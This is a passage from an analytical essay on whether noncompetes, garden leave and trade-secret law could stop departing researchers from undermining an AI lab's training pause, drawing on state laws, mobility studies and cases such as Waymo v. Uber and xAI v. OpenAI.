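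Most researchers at AI labs own shares too, so a lab might offer to buy back a departing researcher's shares in return for a promise not to compete. California courts have been suspicious of similar schemes. In Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson (1984), a medical group had required a doctor to buy 9% of its stock, and the court decided the purchase was a sham to get around the ban. In Hill Medical Corporation v. Wycoff (2001), a court refused to enforce a radiologist's noncompete because the price for his shares included nothing for goodwill. The exception could help a paused lab hold the founders of a startup it had bought outright, but probably not its ordinary staff.

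### What a California lab can still demand

SHRM, an association for human resources managers, notes that Section 16600 leaves in place the duties employees owe while they still have the job. A researcher employed by a paused lab cannot spend evenings training models for a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies after the researcher leaves, and the Edwards court did not decide how far an employer may restrict former staff to protect its secrets.

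A lab could also hire people for a fixed term instead of at will. Under *Ixchel*, if a rival persuades an at-will employee to leave, the old employer must show that the rival did something else wrong, but persuading someone to break a fixed-term contract is a wrong in itself. A lab with two-year contracts could therefore threaten to sue a rival that recruited its staff during a pause. However, researchers would have to agree to those contracts, and the most sought-after ones could probably refuse. Courts also will not order those who sign to keep working.

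It is much less clear whether a California lab could impose garden leave, a notice period in which a departing employee is paid but may not work for anyone else. A lab whose contracts required six months' notice could argue that researchers paid to stay at home are still employees and still owe it their loyalty. But an at-will employee can normally quit immediately, and a judge might regard the six months as a paid noncompete. California's appellate courts have not clearly settled the matter, and a lab that guessed wrong could face claims for damages and legal fees under the 2024 laws. Paid leave that researchers could end whenever they liked would be legally safer, but it would not keep anyone determined to leave.

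### London

English courts presume that a noncompete is void, but they will enforce one that protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Garden leave is common in senior jobs, and courts can order an employee who has agreed to it not to work for competitors until the notice period ends.

Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompetes of six to 12 months to keep some researchers from joining rivals (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). These researchers receive their normal salaries while they wait but have no work to do, so the arrangement is effectively garden leave.

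Noncompetes have not stopped people from leaving DeepMind. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracked moves between labs for a 2025 report that Nolan describes. For every engineer who went from Anthropic to DeepMind, almost 11 went the other way. The ratio for OpenAI, which is based in California and cannot use noncompetes there, was 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. But DeepMind had kept 78% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, while OpenAI had kept 67%. Noncompetes might explain some of that gap, but Anthropic had kept 80% without them, and Meta 64%. Many of DeepMind's staff also work in California, so its figures include people it cannot bind with noncompetes.

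Some of those who leave DeepMind stay in London. David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence there. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was already recruiting researchers and looking for investors in January 2026, within weeks of DeepMind telling staff that he was leaving. It has since raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Nolan. An employer can waive a noncompete, and Google may not have wanted to fight one of its most admired scientists. A lab in the middle of a pause might be less willing to waive one, especially if the new company planned to continue the work the lab had stopped.

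### Florida

Florida law favours employers more than the law almost anywhere else. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, allows noncompetes of up to four years. It also allows up to four years of garden leave on full salary and benefits (Adams, 2025, *Enhanced Noncompetition Bill Becomes Law in Florida*). Any time an employee spends on garden leave without working is deducted from the noncompete period, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so an employer cannot simply add the two together. An older Florida statute still governs agreements outside the new act, and it presumes that most employee noncompetes of more than two years are unreasonable, according to the law firm Berger Singerman.

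The act applies to people who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/HB 1219*. An article on Mondaq puts the threshold between $80,000 and nearly $150,000, depending on the county. Nearly every researcher at a leading AI lab would qualify. The definition of salary excludes bonuses, so long garden leave is cheaper for a company that pays modest salaries and a lot of stock.

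The act also makes it easier for employers to win in court. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, judges must issue a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues, unless the employee proves by clear and convincing evidence that the agreement is unenforceable or is not needed to prevent unfair competition. Such an order matters even if the employee later wins. If a judge keeps a researcher out of a rival lab for nine months, the rival loses most of the head start it would have gained by hiring them.

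None of the leading AI labs has its headquarters in Florida. Florida's act covers employees in other states if they work for a Florida company, so a lab could in theory move its head office to Miami and ask its San Francisco staff to sign four-year noncompetes. Florida would enforce those contracts, but California would treat them as void. The larger obstacle is that researchers would have to agree to sign, when a competitor would hire them without a noncompete.

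### National reforms

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, adopted a nationwide rule similar to California's. It would have banned almost all new noncompetes and cancelled most existing ones. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge particular noncompetes case by case, so each state still decides whether to ban them generally.

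In May 2023 Britain's Conservative government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months, but it never passed a law. The Labour government published a new set of options in November 2025, ranging from a time limit to a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026. The 2023 plan would not have restricted garden leave or paid notice periods, so under a similar law DeepMind could move its 12-month restriction into the notice period, with much the same effect.

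### Does enforcement keep people where they are?

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known argument about section 16600 in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston, both had strong universities and a large electronics industry in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley pulled far ahead. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed this to its more open business culture. Gilson thought the law had helped create that culture. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not, so engineers in California changed jobs more often and spread what they knew.

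Gilson also explained why companies would not have given up noncompetes on their own. Each company gains from binding its own staff, even if all of them would do better in a region where ideas move freely. California's ban took that choice away by accident, since it was drafted in 1872, long before the computer industry existed. Labs considering a pause have almost the reverse problem, because they might all want their researchers to stay for six months, but none of them can legally require it.

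Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They used a monthly US government survey to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. The rate in Silicon Valley was about 40% higher than the sample average. It was about as high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law contributed. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, even though section 16600 covers them too. The economists argue that moving is more beneficial in computing, where companies can combine parts that different firms have designed. If they are right, a ban on noncompetes permits movement but does little to cause it, and researchers at AI labs have plenty of other reasons to move.

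A comparison between states can always pick up some other difference between them. Michigan provides a better test because its law changed. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently without noticing, when it replaced a group of old competition laws. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with other states that still did not enforce noncompetes. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The effect was larger for narrow specialists and for people whose skills were most useful to their current employer.

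An 8% fall is small compared with what a pause would need. If 20 researchers were going to leave a paused lab, an 8% reduction would keep one or two of them. But the figure is an average that includes inventors who had never signed a noncompete and companies that never went to court over one. A lab that bound all of its researchers and sued those who left could expect a bigger effect. Patent records also leave out moves by people who don't file patents at both companies.

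Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers, and the evidence from there is similar. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) estimates that the ban raised movement between jobs by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

The effects on innovation are larger. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei studied state changes that made noncompetes easier or harder to enforce. They found that a typical move towards enforcement led to 16–19% fewer patents over the next ten years, and concluded that the state lost real inventions, not just worthless patents. Jessica Jeffers used employment histories from LinkedIn in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024) and found that stronger enforcement led to fewer departures and fewer new companies, but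 more investment by established companies.

Legal scholars cited such harms in support of the 2023 bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023). The same findings could be a reason for someone who wants AI to advance more slowly to favour noncompetes, but not if enforcement mainly helps incumbents. Jeffers's result suggests that labs that no longer feared losing their staff might spend more on research, and in most years that money would go towards making their models more capable. These studies all cover ordinary industries over several years, so they are weak evidence about a six-month halt at a company whose researchers could each be worth millions of dollars to a competitor.

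### How much time a noncompete would buy

A noncompete delays a researcher's arrival at a rival, and the delay only has to outlast the pause. Suppose researchers leave one month after a pause begins. As in the earlier example, an existing rival needs four months to turn their knowledge into a stronger model, and a spin-out lab needs a year. The table gives the month of the pause in which each would succeed under different restrictions.

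| Restriction on the leavers | Existing rival succeeds | Spin-out lab succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (California) | Month 5 | Month 13 |
| 3 months (Britain's 2023 proposal) | Month 8 | Month 16 |
| 12 months (the longest reported at DeepMind) | Month 17 | Month 25 |
| 4 years (the limit in Florida) | Month 53 | Month 61 |

A six-month pause fails in California but would survive if researchers were bound by a noncompete of only three months, so the short noncompetes that California bans would be quite useful to a lab planning a short pause. A two-year pause would fail even with DeepMind's longest restriction, because the rival would still have seven months left before the pause ended. Only a restriction like Florida's four years would be long enough, and few researchers would accept that.

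These dates hold only if everyone obeys the noncompete. Some researchers would move to a country where the courts wouldn't enforce it, and some rivals would hire researchers despite it and pay the legal bills. The researchers' knowledge would also go out of date while they waited, which the dates don't reflect, so a long restriction is more effective than the table suggests.

A lab would also need the noncompetes in place before it paused. Asking researchers to sign one on the day it stopped training would give the unhappiest of them a reason to leave immediately.

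### The case for letting researchers move

A noncompete works just as well for a lab that is racing as for one that has paused. Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI out of concern that it was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. A 12-month noncompete would have kept them from starting Anthropic for another year, and some might never have left. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. The same noncompete would have delayed safety research at a competitor.

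Free movement also gives cautious researchers much of their bargaining power. If they had to spend a year out of the field before joining a safer lab, at a time when many of them expect AI to change faster than ever, fewer would threaten to leave and fewer managers would believe those who did.

A narrower noncompete could avoid some of this. It might apply only while a lab was pausing, and only to capabilities research at labs that had not paused, so researchers could still move to safety work or to another paused lab. But section 16600 would void even that clause, so the California legislature would have to create an exception, as it did for the sale of a business. Someone would then have to decide which pauses were genuine. Otherwise, a company that had fallen behind could halt one training run, call it a pause and stop its best people from joining competitors.

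## What a researcher takes to the next lab

A noncompete protects a pause only if the researchers it holds back know something useful that their next employer doesn't. Much of what they know isn't secret, because they learned it at university, from published papers or from colleagues who had worked at other labs. The noncompete matters for knowledge that only the paused lab has, and one person can carry some parts of that knowledge far more easily than others.

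### What leaves and what stays

When researchers resign, they normally leave the model weights and code behind. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, too much for anyone to memorize, and copying the files would be theft. Harsh Mehta, who built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research, had no right to take its code to Mirendil. But someone who has built such a platform can probably build the next one faster.

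A departing researcher can remember part of a training recipe, which is the set of choices behind a training run, such as the size of the model and the mixture of data it learns from. Meta published the mixture for its Llama 3 models in 2024: about 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Most leading labs keep such figures secret, but a researcher could memorise four numbers like these and take them to a rival. A full recipe has many more settings, often tuned to one lab's chips and software, and few people will remember all of them.

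Researchers also remember what failed. While Meta was training OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, its researchers tried a simpler optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training). The model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Companies rarely publish such failures. If a rival is testing eight methods one after another, at three weeks each, a newcomer who knows that six of them fail could save it up to 18 weeks.

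Sometimes knowing that an approach works is enough to help another lab reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but the release showed that it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model. DeepSeek may have started before o1 came out, so it is hard to tell how much time OpenAI's announcement saved it. A lab that paused before releasing a model could keep secret that its approach worked, but only until a departing researcher mentioned it.

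Judgement about what to try next is much harder to pass on. It is tacit knowledge, which people carry in memory and habit and find hard to write down. According to *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), Dae-Je Jin worked in one of IBM's semiconductor labs before leading Samsung's development of the 64-megabit memory chip. A company usually has to hire someone like Jin to get this kind of knowledge, and can then apply it to problems that neither it nor his previous employer has met before.

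People who leave together also keep the trust they have built. Nolan reported that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to launch a startup called Discovery Loop. Dean and Ghemawat had worked together for more than two decades, so they already knew each other's strengths. Nolan also reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had brought 20 people from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab before she announced it in February 2025, and that they made up a third of the startup's staff.

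Research teams don't always stay together. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios. An employer can also break up a team by reassigning its members. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind, which reportedly moved most of the original group to other projects. A paused lab that scatters its pretraining team across safety projects may lose some of that team's trust and habits even if nobody resigns.

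### Engineers who moved to Korea and Taiwan

Researchers can use patents to test whether companies learn from the people they hire, because the earlier inventions a patent cites give a rough record of where its ideas came from. Earlier research on semiconductor patents had found that knowledge stayed local in places like Silicon Valley, where engineers often moved between neighbouring companies but rarely left the area. Song and colleagues studied whether engineers who moved abroad took their old employers' ideas with them.

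They looked for people who had filed semiconductor patents for American companies and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. Matching names produced 78 candidates, and removing doubtful cases left 28. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations, 8.39% of them to patents from their former employers. The researchers then paired each cited patent with an uncited one from the same technology class and about the same date. Of the uncited patents, 3.49% came from the former employers.

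The engineers cited their old company's work 48 times, about 2.4 times as often as expected. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about 28 citations. They did not cite patents from their old region significantly more than expected, which suggests that they mainly took knowledge of their old company's work.

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal argue that such simple comparisons overstate how much companies learn from new hires, probably because companies hire people whose work they already use. They compared how often companies cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after the move. The recruit's own role in using those ideas was "surprisingly persistent over time", although Singh and Agrawal had thought colleagues might soon absorb what the recruit knew. A rival that hires one researcher from a paused lab may therefore depend on that person for a long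 time.

Samsung's entry into memory chips in 1983 shows how much hired engineers can add to written designs. NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel refused to license their technology to Samsung. Micron, a start-up short of money, agreed to license its designs but was reluctant to reveal important know-how. Samsung opened a lab in Silicon Valley and hired experienced engineers from IBM, Intel, National Semiconductor and other companies. Six months after Samsung announced its entry, the lab had mastered the design and production of 64-kilobit chips, which competitors had predicted Samsung could not produce within three years. Ten months later the lab had its own design for a 256-kilobit chip, better than the one Micron had licensed.

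However, Samsung took until 1994 to become the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip, and it did so by investing heavily in its own research as well as by hiring. Because Samsung is one of its industry's great successes, its case doesn't show how often companies hire experts and still fail.

Researchers who leave a paused lab can help a weaker company catch up to where that lab stopped. But the pause is meant to delay the next level of capability, which perhaps nobody has reached yet, and the methods they already know may not be enough to get there. Their departure is most dangerous if the paused lab already has results that suggest how to reach that level, such as small experiments showing that a new method will work at larger scale.

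A company may also worry about losing the wrong people. When Hyundai tried to recruit two key Samsung engineers, including Jin, Samsung's chairman appealed to the president of South Korea, who made both return. But some junior engineers who had developed Samsung's most advanced technologies left for Hyundai and LG, and they led the spread of those technologies within Korea. A paused lab that concentrates on keeping its famous scientists could lose its secrets when the people who ran the experiments leave.

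Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found in *Learning-by-Hiring* that companies learned more from new engineers when the companies were less tied to their own past research, when the engineers' expertise was far from the companies' own, and when the engineers worked outside the companies' core technologies. A leading lab that hires a pretraining researcher to do more pretraining meets few of these conditions, unless it is stuck on a problem the researcher's old lab has solved. A new or weaker lab would probably learn more from the same person but would be less likely to have the compute to use what it learned.

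### Hiring AI workers

Recent research tracks AI workers directly, though mostly at ordinary companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) identified about 1.2 million AI workers in 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. It then scored 3,502 public companies by the average share of staff working on AI at the firms their AI workers came from. A company that hired three people from a firm where 10% of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 2% did, would score 8%.

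Companies with higher scores sold more than others with similar staff, capital and materials. A company with twice the score had only about 0.35% higher sales, while earlier studies of IT workers had found an effect four to six times as large. After adjusting for the number of workers involved, however, Wang and colleagues describe the effect of AI hiring as two to three times larger than that of IT hiring. AI staff made up about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT staff.

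The benefit came mainly from hiring people whose previous employers ran many experiments or had few layers of management. Wang and colleagues think such companies produce generalists who can apply their knowledge elsewhere. If so, researchers from frontier labs should be especially useful to a new employer, since experimenting is most of their job.

But the measure of flat management is questionable because it may partly reflect company size. It divides total staff by the number of management levels, counting at most 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20.

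Even very expensive hiring can disappoint. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers pay packages of $200 million to $500 million, and that October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Several of its recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. A rival that recruits from a paused lab still has to give them colleagues who will act on their advice and enough compute.

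In a larger study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether it matters which companies an employer hires from. They used about 535 million job records from 58 countries to map AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They ranked the companies with PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages. Here, a company ranks highly if it hires from other highly ranked companies.

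When a company's PageRank score rose by one standard deviation, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for changes in its workforce and assets. Li and colleagues also found that companies whose rank suddenly jumped were worth about 10% more, on average, over the next few years than similar companies without such a jump.

This is only indirect evidence that hiring spreads secrets. The study measures a company's value, which depends on what investors expect, and not the capability of its AI models. Investors may like a company that attracts sought-after staff even if the newcomers bring nothing secret, or good prospects may attract both investors and staff. The link with earnings was weaker and less certain. The data end in 2022, before most companies had adopted generative AI, and leave out private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

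The study is more informative about how quickly the best places to work can change. The top tenth of companies made 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet in an average year about 27% of the most central American companies dropped out of the leading group, compared with less than 10% in the network for other workers. A paused lab could lose its appeal to new staff fairly quickly, which would make departing researchers harder to replace.

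### What rivals have already learned

Labs lose people all the time, so a rival may already know many of the paused lab's older methods. According to the venture firm SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), OpenAI lost 33% of its recruits within two years, and even Anthropic, which kept a larger share than DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, lost 20%.

SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which can be wrong or out of date. Meta's 64% retention rate covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Anthropic's rapid growth probably explains part of the flow of engineers to it from OpenAI and DeepMind. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) has no new retention figures for individual labs, so Zeki's counts from August 2026 are the most recent guide.

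If the 200-person lab in the earlier example lost staff at the rate of OpenAI's recent hires, it would lose about 19 people in six months even without a pause (200 × (1 − 0.67^0.25)). At Anthropic's rate, it would lose about 11. The 20 departures in the example would therefore be close to normal for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because SignalFire counted all kinds of staff, and people who have been at a lab for years may be less likely to leave than recent hires.

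Ordinary turnover makes a pause less dangerous in one respect, because rivals who have already hired from a lab have less to learn from the next person who leaves it. The knowledge they still lack is mostly recent, so a researcher who resigns just after a breakthrough could matter more than ten who resigned the year before.

A lab's knowledge can also spread to rivals while its own expertise grows. Nolan reported that in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki called this a net loss, but DeepMind was recently hiring about two people for each one who left. If it did so all year, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, though its rivals still gained whatever those 19 knew.

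### How quickly secrets go out of date

A secret loses its value to a rival once the rival has worked it out independently. There seems to be no direct estimate of how long this takes in frontier AI, but the labs' behaviour gives some idea. DeepMind holds back some strategically sensitive papers for six months and reportedly pays some researchers to stay away from rivals for six to 12 months. These payments suggest that it expects at least some of what those researchers know to stay useful to rivals for more than a few weeks.

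Comparisons between countries suggest a similar timescale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If the gap shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved about every six months. But a Chinese lab could match an American model by distilling it or by finding a different method, without learning the American lab's secret. The paper also argues that countries gain little by racing, and rapid catching up supports that argument.

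Suppose, for illustration, that every six months rivals work out half of the lab's methods that are still secret. A researcher who leaves with 12 methods that a rival lacks would bring all 12 by starting there immediately, six after a six-month noncompete, and three after a one-year noncompete. Those three might still be the most valuable, because the methods that rivals find last are probably the hardest to discover.

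Recipes probably go out of date fastest, since a data mixture that suits one model may not suit its successor. Good judgement should last much longer. The trust between teammates does not depend on secrets, so a group that leaves together could still be valuable after everyone has learned its old methods.

What a researcher knows also loses value more slowly if other labs have paused too. If one lab pauses alone, its rivals keep experimenting, and a researcher who leaves in the fifth month takes pre-pause knowledge that is at least four months old. They could bring something newer if the lab has continued small-scale research. In a joint pause, the labs most likely to rediscover each other's methods have all stopped frontier training, so their secrets would stay valuable for longer, which would help a spin-out lab that needs a year to start training.

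### When AI does the research

As AI takes over more research, a lab's advantage depends more on its models and compute and less on what its staff remember. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its unreleased models as well as its chips. Someone who could run 50 experiments a week with a strong internal model might manage only 10 with the weaker model at their next lab. That would help a company that wanted to pause, because departing researchers can take what they remember but not the company's weights or chips.

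Researchers would have less bargaining power for the same reason, as some of them already fear. If a few threatened to resign, managers would have less reason to abandon a pause. A lab might even be able to continue its safety research with a smaller staff.

Automation could make a brief hint more valuable. If a rival's models can turn a rough idea into working code and test it overnight, a departing researcher would only need to tell the rival which idea had worked, and the models could fill in much of the detail. Samsung had to hire experienced engineers to make use of Micron's designs, but a lab with capable AI might need only a single conversation.

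Each researcher may also come to know more. SignalFire reports that one capable engineer with AI tools can now run a product that previously required five or six specialists. If research labs change in the same way, fewer people will each understand more of how a frontier model is made. A lab could afford to pay them more to stay, but each one who left for a rival would bring more knowledge. They would also resemble the generalists whom Wang and colleagues consider especially good at transferring knowledge.

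The rival's models would also rediscover secrets faster without anyone's help. Departing researchers would then matter less, but a lab that paused alone would be no safer, because its rivals would catch up anyway.

Anthropic's June paper found that Claude remained well behind people at choosing goals, so for now a researcher with good judgement would still be worth hiring away from a lab with better models. If AI closes that gap too, the most useful thing a departing researcher could tell a rival might be what the paused lab's models had already discovered.

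## What trade-secret law can and cannot stop

A researcher who tells a new employer what a paused lab's models have discovered may be giving away a trade secret, and the lab could sue. California's ban on noncompetes does not prevent such a suit. But the lab would have to prove much more than the researcher's move to similar work at a rival.

### What the lab must prove

An American company can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), state law, or both. California's statute closely resembles the federal one. Under either, the company must show that it had a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it.

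Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and could not easily find it out by proper means. An unreleased training method would usually qualify if the lab restricted access and had its staff sign confidentiality agreements. Potential value counts, so the method would stay protected even if the lab left it unused during a pause. Publishing the method, for example in a paper explaining the pause, would end that protection.

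Misappropriation is acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. A company that learns a secret from a new employee is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the employee had no right to pass it on.

It is also lawful for a rival to discover the same method independently. In July 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict that Comet Technologies had won against XP Power. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove it could have discovered Comet's claimed secrets lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The ruling leaves more of the burden of proof on the secret's owner, which could be a problem for an AI lab because several competitors may be close to finding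 the same method.

### Skill and memory

Employees can take their general knowledge, skill and experience with them when they leave, even if they acquired all of it at their employer's expense. A researcher who has learned to keep a large training run stable, or to judge which experiments are worth running, can do the same at a competitor. The exact data mixture of an unreleased model is much more likely to be a trade secret. Plenty of knowledge falls between the two, and courts decide those cases one at a time.

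Memorizing a secret does not make it legal to use. In Al Minor & Associates v. Martin (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a man who had contacted his former employer's clients using only his memory of who they were. But a memorized secret is much harder to trace. Downloading a file usually leaves a record on the company's servers, while repeating a few figures in conversation usually leaves none.

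It is even harder to prove that a rival has used the results of a company's failed experiments. These results can be trade secrets, but the rival uses them by not running the same experiments, which leaves almost no evidence.

Trade-secret law probably cannot protect tacit knowledge at all. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that courts increasingly require a company to identify its secret with "sufficient particularity". A lab can hardly do that for know-how its own researchers cannot write down.

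### Inevitable disclosure

A paused lab would rather stop a researcher before they reveal anything. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court may bar someone from a job they could not do without using a former employer's secrets.

The leading case is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for the coming year, accepted a job at Quaker, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. A federal appeals court, applying Illinois law, still upheld an order that kept him from starting the job for about five months. A similar order would cover most of a six-month pause.

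California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive, had left the lock maker Schlage for its competitor Kwikset, and Schlage argued that he would inevitably use Schlage's secrets in his new job. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the court rejected this argument because the doctrine would in effect turn an employment agreement into a noncompete. A California lab therefore has to show that someone has misused its secrets or is threatening to.

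The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) bars judges from issuing an injunction that prevents someone from taking a job. A judge can put conditions on the job, but only based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse trade secrets, not merely because of what they know.

### Waymo v. Uber

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015, shortly before resigning, he downloaded about 14,000 internal files. He then started Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber agreed to buy in August 2016.

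Waymo got some of its best evidence when a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board, which Waymo thought looked very much like its own design. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. In May the judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and Uber fired him later that month. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information.

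Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, a document that tracked the project's progress. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. He also lost an arbitration over his departure that left him owing Google $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy.

This is about as strong as a trade-secret case gets, because Waymo had both the drawing and records of the downloads. Even so, the order on lidar work came 17 months after Levandowski copied the files, and the settlement came 26 months after he copied them. If he had left with only what he remembered, Waymo would have had much less evidence.

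### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI accused one of them, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to a personal device.

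xAI sued OpenAI that September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and almost nothing that OpenAI did. She allowed xAI to try again.

The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI's engineers while applying for a job. xAI said his slides covered its training recipes, which of them had produced the best results, and what had gone wrong in training Grok 4. A competitor would probably find that information more useful than most of xAI's code. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, and this time she did not allow xAI to file another version of the complaint (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*).

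xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets. OpenAI had asked him to present the technical side of a past project, which Lin considered a routine part of hiring. If that were enough, she reasoned, employers could be liable whenever they asked candidates about their work.

xAI also had not shown that the engineers who heard the presentation knew, or should have known, that it contained trade secrets. xAI did not file the slides with its complaint or allege that Li had displayed them, so Lin could not tell how much detail he had given. The first slide was labeled "confidential," but Li might have used the slides only as notes. The engineers might also have thought that the label referred to his agreement to keep OpenAI's recruitment private. Even if they knew that the material was confidential to xAI, it might have been sensitive without being a trade secret.

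Lin added that knowledge alone would not have been enough, because merely hearing a secret does not count as "acquiring" it under the DTSA. The company has to do something to obtain it. xAI could also have won by showing that OpenAI disclosed or used the secrets, but it had alleged only that OpenAI received them. Other judges do not have to follow this ruling, but it suggests that a rival's researchers could hear a fairly detailed account of a paused lab's methods without making their employer liable.

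xAI did better against Li himself. Early in a separate suit it won a temporary order that kept him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. The order came close to banning him from the job, but it was temporary and concerned files that he had allegedly copied. Tishler notes that this success then hurt the case against OpenAI, which could not have used anything through an employee who never started work. For xAI's lawyers that was a setback, but a lab trying to protect a pause would have got what it wanted.

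### Proving what went into a model

A lab usually needs its rival's internal documents to prove that the rival used a secret. It can demand them in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, but a judge can dismiss the case before then. xAI asked for a six-month delay to gather evidence from other litigation. Lin replied that xAI should have finished investigating before it sued.

Beck Reed Riden argues that use of a trade secret is especially hard to prove in AI because even the people who build large models do not fully understand how they work. This probably overstates the difficulty. A training recipe appears in code, settings and experiment records, so an expert could look for it there without understanding the finished model. The difficulty is getting access to those records.

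Unusually fast progress can be evidence that a company took trade secrets. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), a former chief executive of the self-driving company WeRide had allegedly copied its code and founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

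That argument will be harder to make as AI speeds up AI research, because ten weeks of surprising progress will no longer be good evidence of theft. A paused lab would also be comparing its rival's progress with what people could do before the pause, even though the rival had kept improving its tools.

### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than four weeks after xAI lost, and alleged the kind of conduct that Lin had found missing from xAI's complaint. The dispute concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple also sued Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, who worked at Apple for more than 24 years, and Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer.

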